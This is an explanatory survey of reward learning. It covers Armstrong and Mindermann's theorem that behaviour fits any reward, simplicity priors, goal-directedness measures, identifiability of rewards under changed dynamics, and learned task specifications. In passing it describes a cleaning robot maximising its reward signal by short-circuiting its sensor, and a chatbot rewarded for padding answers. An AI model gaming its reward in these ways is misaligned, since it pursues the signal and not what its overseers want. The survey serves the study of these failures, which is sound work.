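They describe a person by a reward R, which expresses what the person wants, and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. The planner is a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the limits of data, they assume that the observer knows the person's policy π completely, meaning what the person would do in every situation.

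Suppose Ana's flat has three rooms in a row: a bedroom, a kitchen and a study. At each step she can move left, stay or move right. Her policy is to go right from the bedroom and to stay where she is in the kitchen or the study. A friend says that Ana wants to get to the study to write, but stops for the food in the kitchen on the way. On this account, the reward is 1 for each step that ends in the study, and the planner heads for the room with the highest reward but stops at food. A second observer says that Ana plans perfectly and likes the kitchen as much as the study. Both accounts fit everything Ana would ever do.

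Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy. They prove it in one line by defining, for a given policy π, a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. With a suitable planner, Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with her loving the study, hating it or caring only about the weather.

### What a wrong reward can cost

Suppose an assistant chooses Ana's moves for ten steps, starting in the kitchen. If she wants to be in the study, her reward is 1 for each step there, and the best the assistant can do is give her ten steps there. If her reward is the opposite, −1 for each step in the study, the best it can do is keep her out. An assistant that gives her G steps in the study has a regret of 10 − G under the first reward and G under the second. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is half the worst possible regret.

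The same reasoning works in any environment. Let M and m be the highest and lowest returns that any policy can get under R. A policy with return G has regret M − G under R and G − m under −R. These sum to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves the bound for robots whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. Without further assumptions, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is faulty. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version with two states, either of which may be the one that gives reward. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between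 them, which loses half the attainable value.

These bounds assume that every reward is possible. The usual way to avoid them is to use a prior that gives some rewards low probability, and a simplicity prior is the obvious candidate.

### Short descriptions of the wrong goal

Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity to measure the length of a planner and a reward together. They build three planner-reward pairs from the policy alone and call these pairs degenerate. The last column shows what an assistant would do for Ana if it maximised each reward.

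| Planner | Reward | Assistant's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action that pays most now | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Holds her to her habit, including the kitchen |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action that pays least now | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Never lets her settle in the study |

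Each pair consists of a program for π and a short wrapper that doesn't get longer when the person is more complicated. The indifferent planner needs an instruction to ignore the reward. The greedy reward needs a line that runs π and returns 1 if the action matches, and the greedy planner needs a loop that compares the available actions. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs.

No compatible planner-reward pair can be much shorter than π either, because applying the planner to the reward produces π. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for someone's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each conversion takes 100 bits. Every compatible pair is then at least 999,900 bits long, and the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100.

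A similar trick reverses the intended reward. Suppose the friend's account of Ana is changed so that the reward is −1 for each step in the study, and her planner flips the sign of any reward and then plans as the friend's planner would. The two changes cancel, so the policy is the same, and the description grows by little more than two minus signs. An assistant that acted on this account would keep her out of the study.

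### Where the argument is weakest

Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 200 bits shorter than another is 2²⁰⁰ times as probable, even if both are about a million bits long. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, which leaves open whether the intended pair is itself the shortest. If the shortest program for Ana's behaviour worked by running the friend's planner on the friend's reward, each degenerate pair would contain that program plus a wrapper, and the prior would favour the friend's pair. Similarly, the result about negation limits the difference in length between the original pair and the negated one but doesn't show which is shorter. If the negated pair took 10 more bits, the prior would favour the original by about 1,000 to 1.

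The conclusion about degenerate pairs therefore also depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any decomposition people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest one. They give three reasons for it. First, a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and even contradict themselves when the order of questions changes, so choosing one decomposition adds information that isn't in the policy. Third, nobody has found a simple method for inferring goals from behaviour, despite a very long search.

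The first reason shows only that the intended pair is long, but the policy is long too, and the argument works only if the pair is longer. The blog post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* addresses this more directly by arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. Ana's policy is "stay" in both the kitchen and the study, and the friend calls one of these a mistake and the other a success. The policy doesn't contain that distinction, so the intended pair has to add it. The degenerate pairs don't, because they treat every action as equally good or equally bad. This is a good reason to expect the intended pair to be longer, though it would fail if some short rule could identify the mistakes from the policy.

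An earlier draft contained a formal version of this step. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer objected that its key assumption was unjustified and that the constant in the result might be very large. The reviewer found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the score, but still asked for less emphasis on the regret bound, which Everitt and colleagues had already proved.

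The choice of programming language matters too, since somebody could tailor one to the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that converting any pair into a degenerate or negated one add at most c bits, where c seems intuitively low. This requirement is vague but mild, since ordinary languages express a minus sign or a loop over actions in a few symbols. Somebody would already have to know the intended pair to design a language that favoured it. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) argues more broadly that compressibility is a particular assumption about the world, though people often present it as an objective measure of simplicity.

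Changing the measure of complexity helps only a little. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the program's length. The indifferent planner is unaffected because it only runs π. The greedy planner seems slower because it must run π once for each available action, which is three times in Ana's case. But if planners can access the reward's program, a greedy planner can detect the wrapper and run π only once. Penalising only the reward's complexity selects the zero reward, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a hybrid that is indifferent in half the situations and greedy in the other half can still meet this requirement.

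These results concern program length and closely related measures. An editor's note to Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* says that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularisation used in machine learning, but it suggests that they would fail too.

### The comparison with physics

The argument may be too strong, because it would also apply to physics, where a preference for simple laws has worked well. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they could also build a degenerate pair whose "laws" print the whole list of events whatever the initial conditions. This pair is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the events. So either near-ties of this kind are harmless, or physics differs from the study of goals in some relevant way.

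Physics may differ in that the true laws may well be the shortest way to generate the events, whereas nobody knows whether the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains anything like a planner and a reward. It might simulate neurons instead, and someone would still have to decide which parts of the simulation count as wanting. The answers are also used differently. A physicist who forecasts with the degenerate laws gets the right forecasts, and goes wrong only when asking what would have happened from different starting conditions. A wrong reward also predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, but the assistant then maximises it, and maximising different candidate rewards leads to different actions.

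The objection shows that near-ties in length do not by themselves prevent us from using simplicity to infer goals. But this approach still requires a reason to think that the intended pair is the shortest, and so far nobody has one.

### Assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational that no amount of observation can supply. They point out that people often agree about one another's goals, and infer that people must already share such assumptions.

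The most common assumption about the planner is Boltzmann rationality, which fixes the planner and leaves only the reward to learn. This works when mistakes are random, but Ana mistakenly stays in the kitchen every time, so a learner that assumes random mistakes will conclude that she likes it there. Evans and colleagues instead infer preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, but this requires the right list of biases.

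A commenter quoted in *reward learning summary* suggested a prior that favours planners that do well on randomly chosen rewards, arguing that evolution would favour them too. Such a prior would make the indifferent and anti-greedy planners improbable. But a perfect planner does best on random rewards, so the prior would also push the learner towards the second observer's view that Ana simply likes the kitchen.

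In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two rewards are exact opposites for this decision, but she calls in both cases. Looking inside her head might help to tell them apart, because the program behind the action would estimate her chances from the cards in one case and from Bob's manner in the other. But reading a goal from a program requires assuming that its variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a brain have no names.

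Adding assumptions one at a time may not be enough. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong accepts that any particular bad reward is easy to rule out, but expects many others simpler than the intended one to remain. Ruling them all out, he argues, amounts to writing the intended reward by hand. A commenter disagreed and proposed scoring each pair on examples of what people do and avoid, such as using a knife to make a sandwich but not to stab themselves. That would certainly remove the anti-greedy reward, but the two could not agree on whether the remaining rewards would be safe to maximise.

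### Scoring goals by how much they compress

Another line of work asks how well a goal summarises behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy's measure, which Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write in a compact form, gives each policy π the score

g(π) = max over u, M of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ]

Here u is a candidate goal, M is a machine that supplies beliefs about the environment, and the minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much of u as π does. A goal scores highly if its description is much shorter than that of any policy that achieves it at least as well as π.

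This rules out the degenerate rewards. Every policy, including very short ones, does equally well on the zero reward, so its score is around zero at best. The greedy reward is about as long as π, so the subtraction leaves a score of almost zero. π does as badly as possible on the anti-greedy reward, so any policy does at least as well and the score is negative. The negation of a real goal scores poorly for a similar reason, provided the person is good at pursuing the original goal.

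That condition is strong, and Ana doesn't meet it. Someone who stayed put in every room would spend as much time in the study as she does, so a very short policy matches hers and the friend's reward scores close to nothing. The measure finds goals that people pursue effectively, but the hard cases for reward learning are goals that people pursue badly. Also, in an environment that a computer can simulate, a short program can find the best policy by searching every possibility, so even expert behaviour has a short description unless the measure also penalises computing time.

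In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes's rule to compare two ways of describing a system. A device description maps each input directly to an output. An agent description states a goal and assumes the system pursues it, apart from occasional random errors. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, and a thermostat is about equally easy either way. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo can be described far more briefly by the goal of winning than by a list of its weights.

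The general version weights the descriptions by a simplicity prior. Orseau and colleagues note that any agent can also be described as a device, and that this lengthens the description by at most the length of an interpreter that turns goals into actions. They therefore suggest a prior that takes computing time into account. Their grid-world test has only four candidate goals, one for each coloured balloon, and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The degenerate rewards cannot arise there because they are not among the four candidates. The method also assumes that errors are random, so it would treat Ana's regular stop in the kitchen as evidence for another goal or for a device.

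Xu and Rivera measure a goal's simplicity by sparsity instead of program length, so a simple goal rewards few states or transitions. They trained classifiers to tell policies optimised for such goals from other policies. The classifiers worked in small random environments but gave mixed results in a simulated taxi task, where policies deliberately made incoherent scored about as high as the originals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts the maximum causal entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning and does not use description length. All these measures fix the planner in advance, usually as near-optimal with some noise. They are therefore normative assumptions in mathematical form, and are only as good as their model of human error.

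### Watching people in more environments

If an observer knows that someone plans optimally, watching them under different dynamics can remove much of the ambiguity about their reward. This doesn't work when the observer doesn't know how the person plans. Suppose someone takes the food out of Ana's kitchen and she now walks straight through to the study. The friend says that the temptation has gone, and the second observer says that she liked the kitchen for its food. Both explanations predict the same movements in every flat.

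The blog post *toy model of preference bias and extra information* works through a similar case with money. A bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, but hearing the number 60 beforehand raises each bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. An unbiased bidder who enjoys naming prices close to numbers he has just heard would bid the same. So would someone who prefers dark chocolate but adds €10 when the seller says "sweet" and subtracts €10 when the seller says "sour". The post lists six such combinations of preference and bias, and choosing between them takes log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits of information that the bids do not contain.

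An experimenter could let the bidder choose the number. The unbiased bidder would choose 0, because then naming a low price would please him, whereas someone who thinks the number is irrelevant might pick one at random. If the bidder does pick at random, the unbiased account needs an extra reward to explain it, which looks contrived. The post argues that this looks contrived only to people who already assume that bidders want money and are fairly good at getting it. That argument is not fully convincing, because every such addition takes more bits, and enough experiments could make the unbiased account longer than the ordinary one. The indifferent planner, however, never needs these additions. Each new environment adds to the policy that every explanation must reproduce, but the wrapper stays the same length.

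### What follows for preference data

In preference learning, a choice model such as the Bradley–Terry formula takes the planner's place. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, annotators pick the longer one 73% of the time. Let g be the difference in reward between the longer answer and the shorter one, and b a bias towards length in the annotators' picks:

P(longer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + b)))

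The data show only that g + b = 1. People may really value the extra length (g = 1, b = 0), be indifferent to it but mistake it for effort (g = 0, b = 1), or dislike it but be misled twice as strongly (g = −1, b = 2). More comparisons give a more precise estimate of the sum, but they don't show how much of it is g and how much is b. Favouring simpler models doesn't settle this either, because a term for length takes about as many bits in the choice model as in the reward.

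The Bradley–Terry model sets b to zero, so the whole effect goes into the reward. A complexity penalty only delays this. Each of these picks takes 1 bit to record without a term for length and 0.84 bits with one, so after 125 such comparisons the savings offset a term that takes 20 bits to describe. A chatbot trained on the resulting reward is then rewarded for padding its answers. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn more generally that a system may mistake human irrationality for human values and then optimise for it.

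The Bradley–Terry formula also fixes the sign of the reward by assumption. Annotators who reliably picked the answer they thought worse would produce the same data as annotators with the opposite reward who picked the answer they thought better. The formula excludes the first possibility by requiring its noise scale β to be positive. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but the designer makes it without inferring it from the data.

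A simplicity penalty can remove features that fit only the noise in annotators' choices. To remove a bias that annotators share, a designer needs a different kind of information, such as judgements from people who had more time or knew about the bias. Using those judgements as a correction assumes that slower, better-informed choices are closer to what people want.

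## Sparse and low-rank rewards when the environment's dynamics change

Most theory of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator makes only random mistakes and has no systematic biases. This assumption makes the reward easier to infer. It also lets researchers write down every reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour and work out when one of those rewards will fail in a new environment.

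### Penalties on non-zero rewards

The preference for simple rewards goes back to the field's first algorithms. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed choosing the reward that best separates the expert's actions from the alternatives, with a penalty on its size. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the objective for a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. In simplified notation it is:

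maximise Σₛ [ Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, next-best action) ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy. The search covers only rewards under which the expert's action is at least as good as any other, and it caps the size of each R(s). The L1 penalty Σₛ |R(s)| tends to set values of R(s) to exactly zero. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a larger λ therefore gives a reward that is non-zero in only a few states.

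Doubling R doubles both parts of this objective, so the best reward is either zero everywhere or as large as the cap allows. The switch between the two can be sudden. In the experiments in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the method began to return the zero reward once λ reached about 1.

Komanduru and Honorio instead minimise Σₛ |R(s)| while requiring the expert's action to beat every alternative by at least 1. They prove that, for n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. The guarantee applies only to the environment that produced the samples.

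A related approach limits the number of features. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started with the state variables and their products, and kept those that best predicted how probable each expert trajectory was. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an agent trained on the resulting reward scored 455 out of 500, compared with 115 when the reward used all the candidate features. On two other control tasks, the small and full sets did about equally well. The tests show that dropping features can reduce noise. They varied the starting position but not the physics, so they don't show whether dropping features helps when the dynamics change.

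Amin and Singh give an example in which the sparsest explanation is wrong. An agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The reward may be only at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at y, a square on the way. An L1 penalty favours the first explanation. But when the walls move so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y.

### Every reward that fits a policy

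The usual model of a nearly rational expert is causal entropy maximisation, which treats randomness as a bonus on top of the reward. Let V(s) be the highest expected total of reward and bonus from state s onwards. With the bonus at weight 1, the expert chooses action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp( r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) )

where E averages over the next state s′. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy and V. An observer can learn π by watching, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function v of the state can take V's place:

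r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

Every choice of v gives a reward for which π is the best policy, and every reward that fits has this form. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent constraints because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one number per state free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

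If v = 0, the reward is log π(a|s), which rewards the agent for doing what the expert used to do. The best policy under this reward is the expert's old policy, even when the dynamics change. An agent trained on it fits the demonstrations perfectly but learns no more from them than it would by copying the expert.

For other choices of v, let u = v − V be the difference between the chosen function and the true one. The learned reward then differs from the true reward by u(s) − γE_old[u(s′)], where E_old averages over next states under the old dynamics. Under the old dynamics this is potential shaping and does no harm. Under new dynamics, harmless shaping would need the new average, so an error remains:

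γ( E_new[u(s′)] − E_old[u(s′)] )

The error is zero wherever the dynamics are unchanged, and it is zero everywhere if u is constant. Otherwise, the learned reward still depends partly on the old dynamics.

The earlier corridor example shows this effect. The stepping-stone reward still worked after the rewiring because it rewarded movements between cells. A version defined on cells and buttons gives 0.9 for pressing right in cell 1, −1 for pressing left in cell 2, and 0 otherwise. The two versions are equivalent in the original corridor. After the rewiring, the button version gives the agent 0.9 each time it presses right and hits the wall, for a return of 9, and the agent never reaches the charger.

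If the true reward is non-zero in only a few places, adding u(s) − γE_old[u(s′)] will usually make it non-zero in many more, so a simplicity penalty will tend to remove this term, which depends on the old dynamics. This is a reason to expect the penalty to help when the dynamics change. But adding the term can also produce wrong rewards that are simple, and the penalty may not remove those.

### Experts in more than one environment

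Observing the same expert in a second environment helps identify the reward, because a wrong reward that still fits the expert's behaviour must differ from the true one by harmless shaping in both environments. If the dynamics differ enough, the only such difference is a constant, which never changes the best policy. Cao and colleagues show that observing two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors can also identify the reward up to a constant.

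Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They combine the two sets of transition probabilities into one matrix and check whether its rank, the number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. If so, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. They also show that the reward is easier to identify when it is a weighted sum of a small set of known features. A simplicity assumption therefore does help here, provided the designer already has the right features.

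No number of experts is enough to identify the full reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. For example, a gardener who waters her plants on dry days gives no evidence about whether she enjoys sunshine, because she can't affect the weather. Not knowing this part of the reward is harmless until someone uses the learned reward in a setting where the agent controls the light, such as a greenhouse with lamps.

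Rolland and colleagues assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how this assumption can mislead. Its example has two states, which we can call rooms, and the expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in room 1.

- In the first environment, either action leads to room 0 with probability 75%. The expert's choices make no difference, so it acts at random.
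- In the second, either action leads to room 0 with probability 25%, except that one action in room 0 raises this slightly.

Even a very slight exception is enough to pass the rank test, so exact knowledge of both policies would identify the reward. But the expert still acts almost at random, and the negated reward, −1 for room 1, fits its behaviour almost as well as the true reward. In a third environment, one action leaves room 1 and the other stays, while room 0 always leads back to room 1. There, an agent with the true reward would choose to leave about 34% of the time, and an agent with the negated reward about 64%. An L1 penalty doesn't distinguish between the two rewards because they are the same size. It would favour the zero reward, which also fits almost as well.

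Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The harmless changes to a reward in each environment form a flat subspace, and the angle θ measures how far apart the subspaces for two environments lie, leaving aside the constants they share. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to

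ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

Halving a small angle roughly quadruples this bound. In a simulated grid, the experts faced winds from two directions. Stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned rewards then transferred better to a grid with a third wind direction and to one with the actions swapped.

With one expert, the bound on the loss grows with the squared sine of the largest angle between the old and new dynamics, so it is useful only when the two are similar. Both this bound and the one for two experts can be extremely loose. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and the standard entropy bonus at weight 1, the two-expert bound includes a factor of about two trillion. Both are worst-case bounds, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far they can be tightened.

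### Choosing the environments

A researcher who can design the environments needs few of them to learn an expert's reward. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for a perfectly rational expert whose reward depends only on the state. The first environments pair up the states and let the expert either stay or switch, and the preferred state of each pair advances to the next round. This knockout finds the state with the highest reward, and a similar one finds the lowest. Later environments offer the expert a choice between staying in a given state and a gamble between the best and worst ones. Adjusting the odds until the expert is indifferent shows where that state's reward falls between the lowest and highest. Each environment can test every state at once, so measuring the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the range takes about 21 environments.

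Few researchers can change an environment's dynamics in this way, so Amin and Singh also tested a version that could only move walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the other 94 had none. They measured the largest error in any square's estimated reward. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of the many mazes and values of λ they tried. After 25 mazes chosen to be informative, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random.

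All of these methods used an L1 penalty, which suited the sparse true reward, but the penalty could not make up for training on only one maze. With many mazes, the exact value of λ hardly mattered as long as it was not too large.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gave the first guarantees for this kind of active choice with a limited number of demonstrations. The method cycles through the available environments as a warm-up, then requests each new demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. After the warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. Environments outside the set have an additional error that depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available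 environments reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

They learned rewards from 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments, then tested those rewards on 1,000 unseen environments. The figures below are the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 13.6 |
| Cycling through all ten | 19.6 |
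| Copying the expert in one environment | 20.0 |
| Learning a reward in one environment | 24.4 |

Learning a reward in a single environment did worse than copying the expert in that environment. This can happen because setting v = 0 in the reward formula reproduces the old policy, and other choices of v can be worse. The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee does not cover it. In a separate test, some of the most useful mazes had no reachable goal. The expert wandered at random in them, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. The experiments covered only small environments with finitely many states, and the theory requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

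### Rewards that depend only on the state

Designers who have demonstrations from only one environment commonly make the reward depend on the state but not the action. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) often selects a state-only reward to help it transfer.

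Making the reward depend only on the state is also a simplicity assumption, but it is a fixed limit instead of a penalty. In a grid of 25 cells with five actions, it cuts the reward from 125 numbers to 25. It also rules out the button reward in the corridor and, unless the expert acts completely at random, the reward log π(a|s). A reward that doesn't depend on actions can encode less information about how actions worked under the old dynamics.

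The reward formula shows when the restriction is enough. If r(s, a) and r(s, b) must be equal, then

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ( E_a[v(s′)] − E_b[v(s′)] )

where E_a and E_b average over the next state after each action. The expert's relative preference for two actions therefore reveals the difference in value between the places they lead to. In the corridor, the expert's choices in cell 1 reveal how much better cell 2 is than cell 1, and its choices in cell 2 reveal how much better cell 3 is than cell 1. That determines v up to a constant, and therefore the reward too. Rolland and colleagues give the general condition, which is that the actions' effects must differ enough to link the values of all the states.

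The two-room example fails this condition in its first environment, where both actions have the same effect. The true reward and its negation both depend only on the state, so the restriction rules out neither. The restriction also gives the wrong answer when people care about actions, for instance when a driver dislikes braking hard. A state-only model must then attribute the driver's caution to the places the car passes through.

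### Few switches and few features

Shehab and colleagues provide the most direct test of simplicity as a way to choose among all the rewards that fit. They study rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores, becomes thirsty and later heads home. The formula then applies at each time step t:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[v_{t+1}(s′)] + v_t(s)

with v equal to zero after the last step. This makes the ambiguity much worse, because there is now a free number for every state at every step. In their grid of 25 cells and 50 steps, that makes 1,250 free numbers. But the formula is linear in r and v, so a computer can search the whole set of fitting rewards for the simplest one. They define "simplest" in two ways.

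The minimal-switching problem is to find a reward that explains the policy and changes at the fewest time steps. A fast method solves it exactly, although problems of this kind are usually hard to solve exactly. The method starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards for as long as a single unchanging reward can explain the policy. When no single reward can, it records a switch and starts a new interval. Shehab and colleagues prove that no other reward that explains the policy has fewer switches.

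The minimal-rank problem assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted mixture of a few fixed features, such as being at home or being at the water. The features and weights are not known in advance. If each step's rewards form one column of a matrix, the rank of that matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so the nuclear norm replaces rank in the same way that an L1 penalty replaces a count of non-zero entries.

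The switching method was tested on random rewards with five switches each. When given only demonstrations, it accepted any reward that fitted the estimated policy to within the sampling error. The agreement score in the table is 1 when the method divides the 50 steps correctly and about 0 when it does no better than chance.

| Demonstrations | Switches found (of 5) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
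| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The method never found more switches than there were. Shehab and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the method gives a simpler explanation when the data leave more uncertainty. The same thing happened in the two-reward example, where the method chose the simpler reward until there was enough data to rule it out. With 200,000 demonstrations of a task on 25 cells, the simplest reward that fit the data missed about four out of five changes in the goal.

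### Transfer to two altered grids

For the transfer test, Shehab and colleagues used a true reward with two features, home and water, whose weights drifted randomly over time. They learned a reward in an open grid using the low-rank method, then trained a new policy on that reward in two altered grids. One had added walls, and the other had sticky cells, where every action left the agent in place with probability 0.8.

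Each policy's score is the log-likelihood it gave to trajectories from an agent with the true reward, so higher is better. The scores appear to be per-step averages, in which case choosing uniformly at random among the five actions would score −1.609.

| Policy | Walls added | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Trained on the low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
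| Old policy, reused unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Trained on a dynamic IRL reward | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Trained on a maximum-entropy IRL reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The low-rank reward did clearly better than the other learned rewards. It closed 94% of the gap between reusing the old policy and using the true reward in the grid with walls, and 73% in the sticky grid. A plausible reason is that the true reward has rank 2, while the values an agent expects under the old dynamics change as the final step approaches. Mixing those values into the reward generally raises its rank, so minimising the rank tends to remove them.

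The other two methods often did worse than reusing the old policy without any reward learning. Dynamic IRL, which assumes that the weights drift at random, did worse than the old policy in the grid with walls but better in the sticky one. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse in both. It was given the true features but could only learn a reward that stayed constant over time, which was the wrong kind of simplicity for this task. Both methods learned state-only rewards, and the true reward was also state-only, so that restriction was not enough to make the learned rewards transfer.

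The changes to the grids were small. Reusing the old policy lowered the probability of each correct step by only about 4% in the grid with walls and 8% in the sticky one. Neither change moved the goals or reversed the effect of an action, as the rewiring of the corridor did. The table has no error bars, and the scores measure how closely a policy resembled the best one, not how much reward it lost.

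The learner also received the expert's exact policy in this test. Given how many demonstrations the switching method needed, the low-rank reward might transfer less well when learned from realistic amounts of data. Shehab and colleagues did not test whether the minimal-switching reward transfers.

A more basic limit is that the experiment used a true reward built from two features and a search for rewards with few features. It shows that a simplicity penalty can recover a simple reward from among a huge number of complicated ones that fit equally well, but not what happens when a wrong reward is simpler than the true one. Testing that would require a true reward of, say, rank 5 and a rank-2 proxy that explains the same policy in the open grid but recommends different actions once walls are added.

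## Rewards written as automata, programs or short lists of criteria

Rank and the number of switches are proxies for description length. If a reward is written as an automaton, a program or a list of criteria, we can measure its length directly. A written reward can also refer to chargers and water instead of numbered cells, so it may keep its meaning when the map changes. This is also true of long written rewards, so success on a new map would not by itself show that simplicity helped.

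### Tasks as automata and formulas

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot must reach a yellow tile to recharge, without touching red lava. If it steps on blue water, it must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. A reward that depends only on the current tile can't express this rule, because recharging is acceptable only if the robot is dry.

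A finite automaton supplies the missing memory. It has a few states, and each colour the robot steps on either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A run succeeds if the automaton ends in a state marked as accepting, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Temporal logic expresses such rules as formulas. With H for "at every step so far" and P for "at some step so far", recharging while avoiding lava is

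H(not red) and P(yellow)

The drying rule needs one more operator, "since". Whenever the robot is on yellow and has ever touched blue, it must have stayed off blue since it last touched brown. Automata and formulas are both called task specifications.

To show why a reward's form matters, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned an ordinary reward, which adds up numbers along the path, for recharging while avoiding lava. The best path under this reward avoided the lava on the original map, but went through the lava after they removed one charging tile. Under a specification, a run that touches lava scores 0 whatever else it achieves. The researchers conclude that a learned formula would survive the change, but they did not run the formula on the altered map. Their argument is good, but it depends on the all-or-nothing reward and would work equally well for a very long formula. An all-or-nothing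 reward also gives the agent no guidance if no route satisfies the specification, because every route then scores 0.

### Scoring a formula against chance

Almost any behaviour satisfies some formula, so the method asks how much better the demonstrators do than chance. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a formula, and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. For n demonstrations, the score is

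n · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

if p is at least q, and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the KL divergence between the demonstrators' success rate and the chance rate. It follows from assuming that demonstrators satisfy the formula with probability p and are otherwise as random as possible. If all five of five demonstrations satisfy a formula that random actions satisfy half the time, the score is 3.5. If random actions satisfy it only 1% of the time, the score is 23.0, which makes that formula about 310 million times as probable as the easy one.

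This score has no term for length, and all candidates start out equally probable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas, one stricter than the other, the stricter one scores at least as well. In the limit, this favours a formula that accepts only the five demonstrated runs. That didn't happen here because a small grammar generated only 930 candidates. Since these are equally probable, picking one takes 9.9 bits regardless of its length, so whoever wrote the grammar had already chosen what counts as simple.

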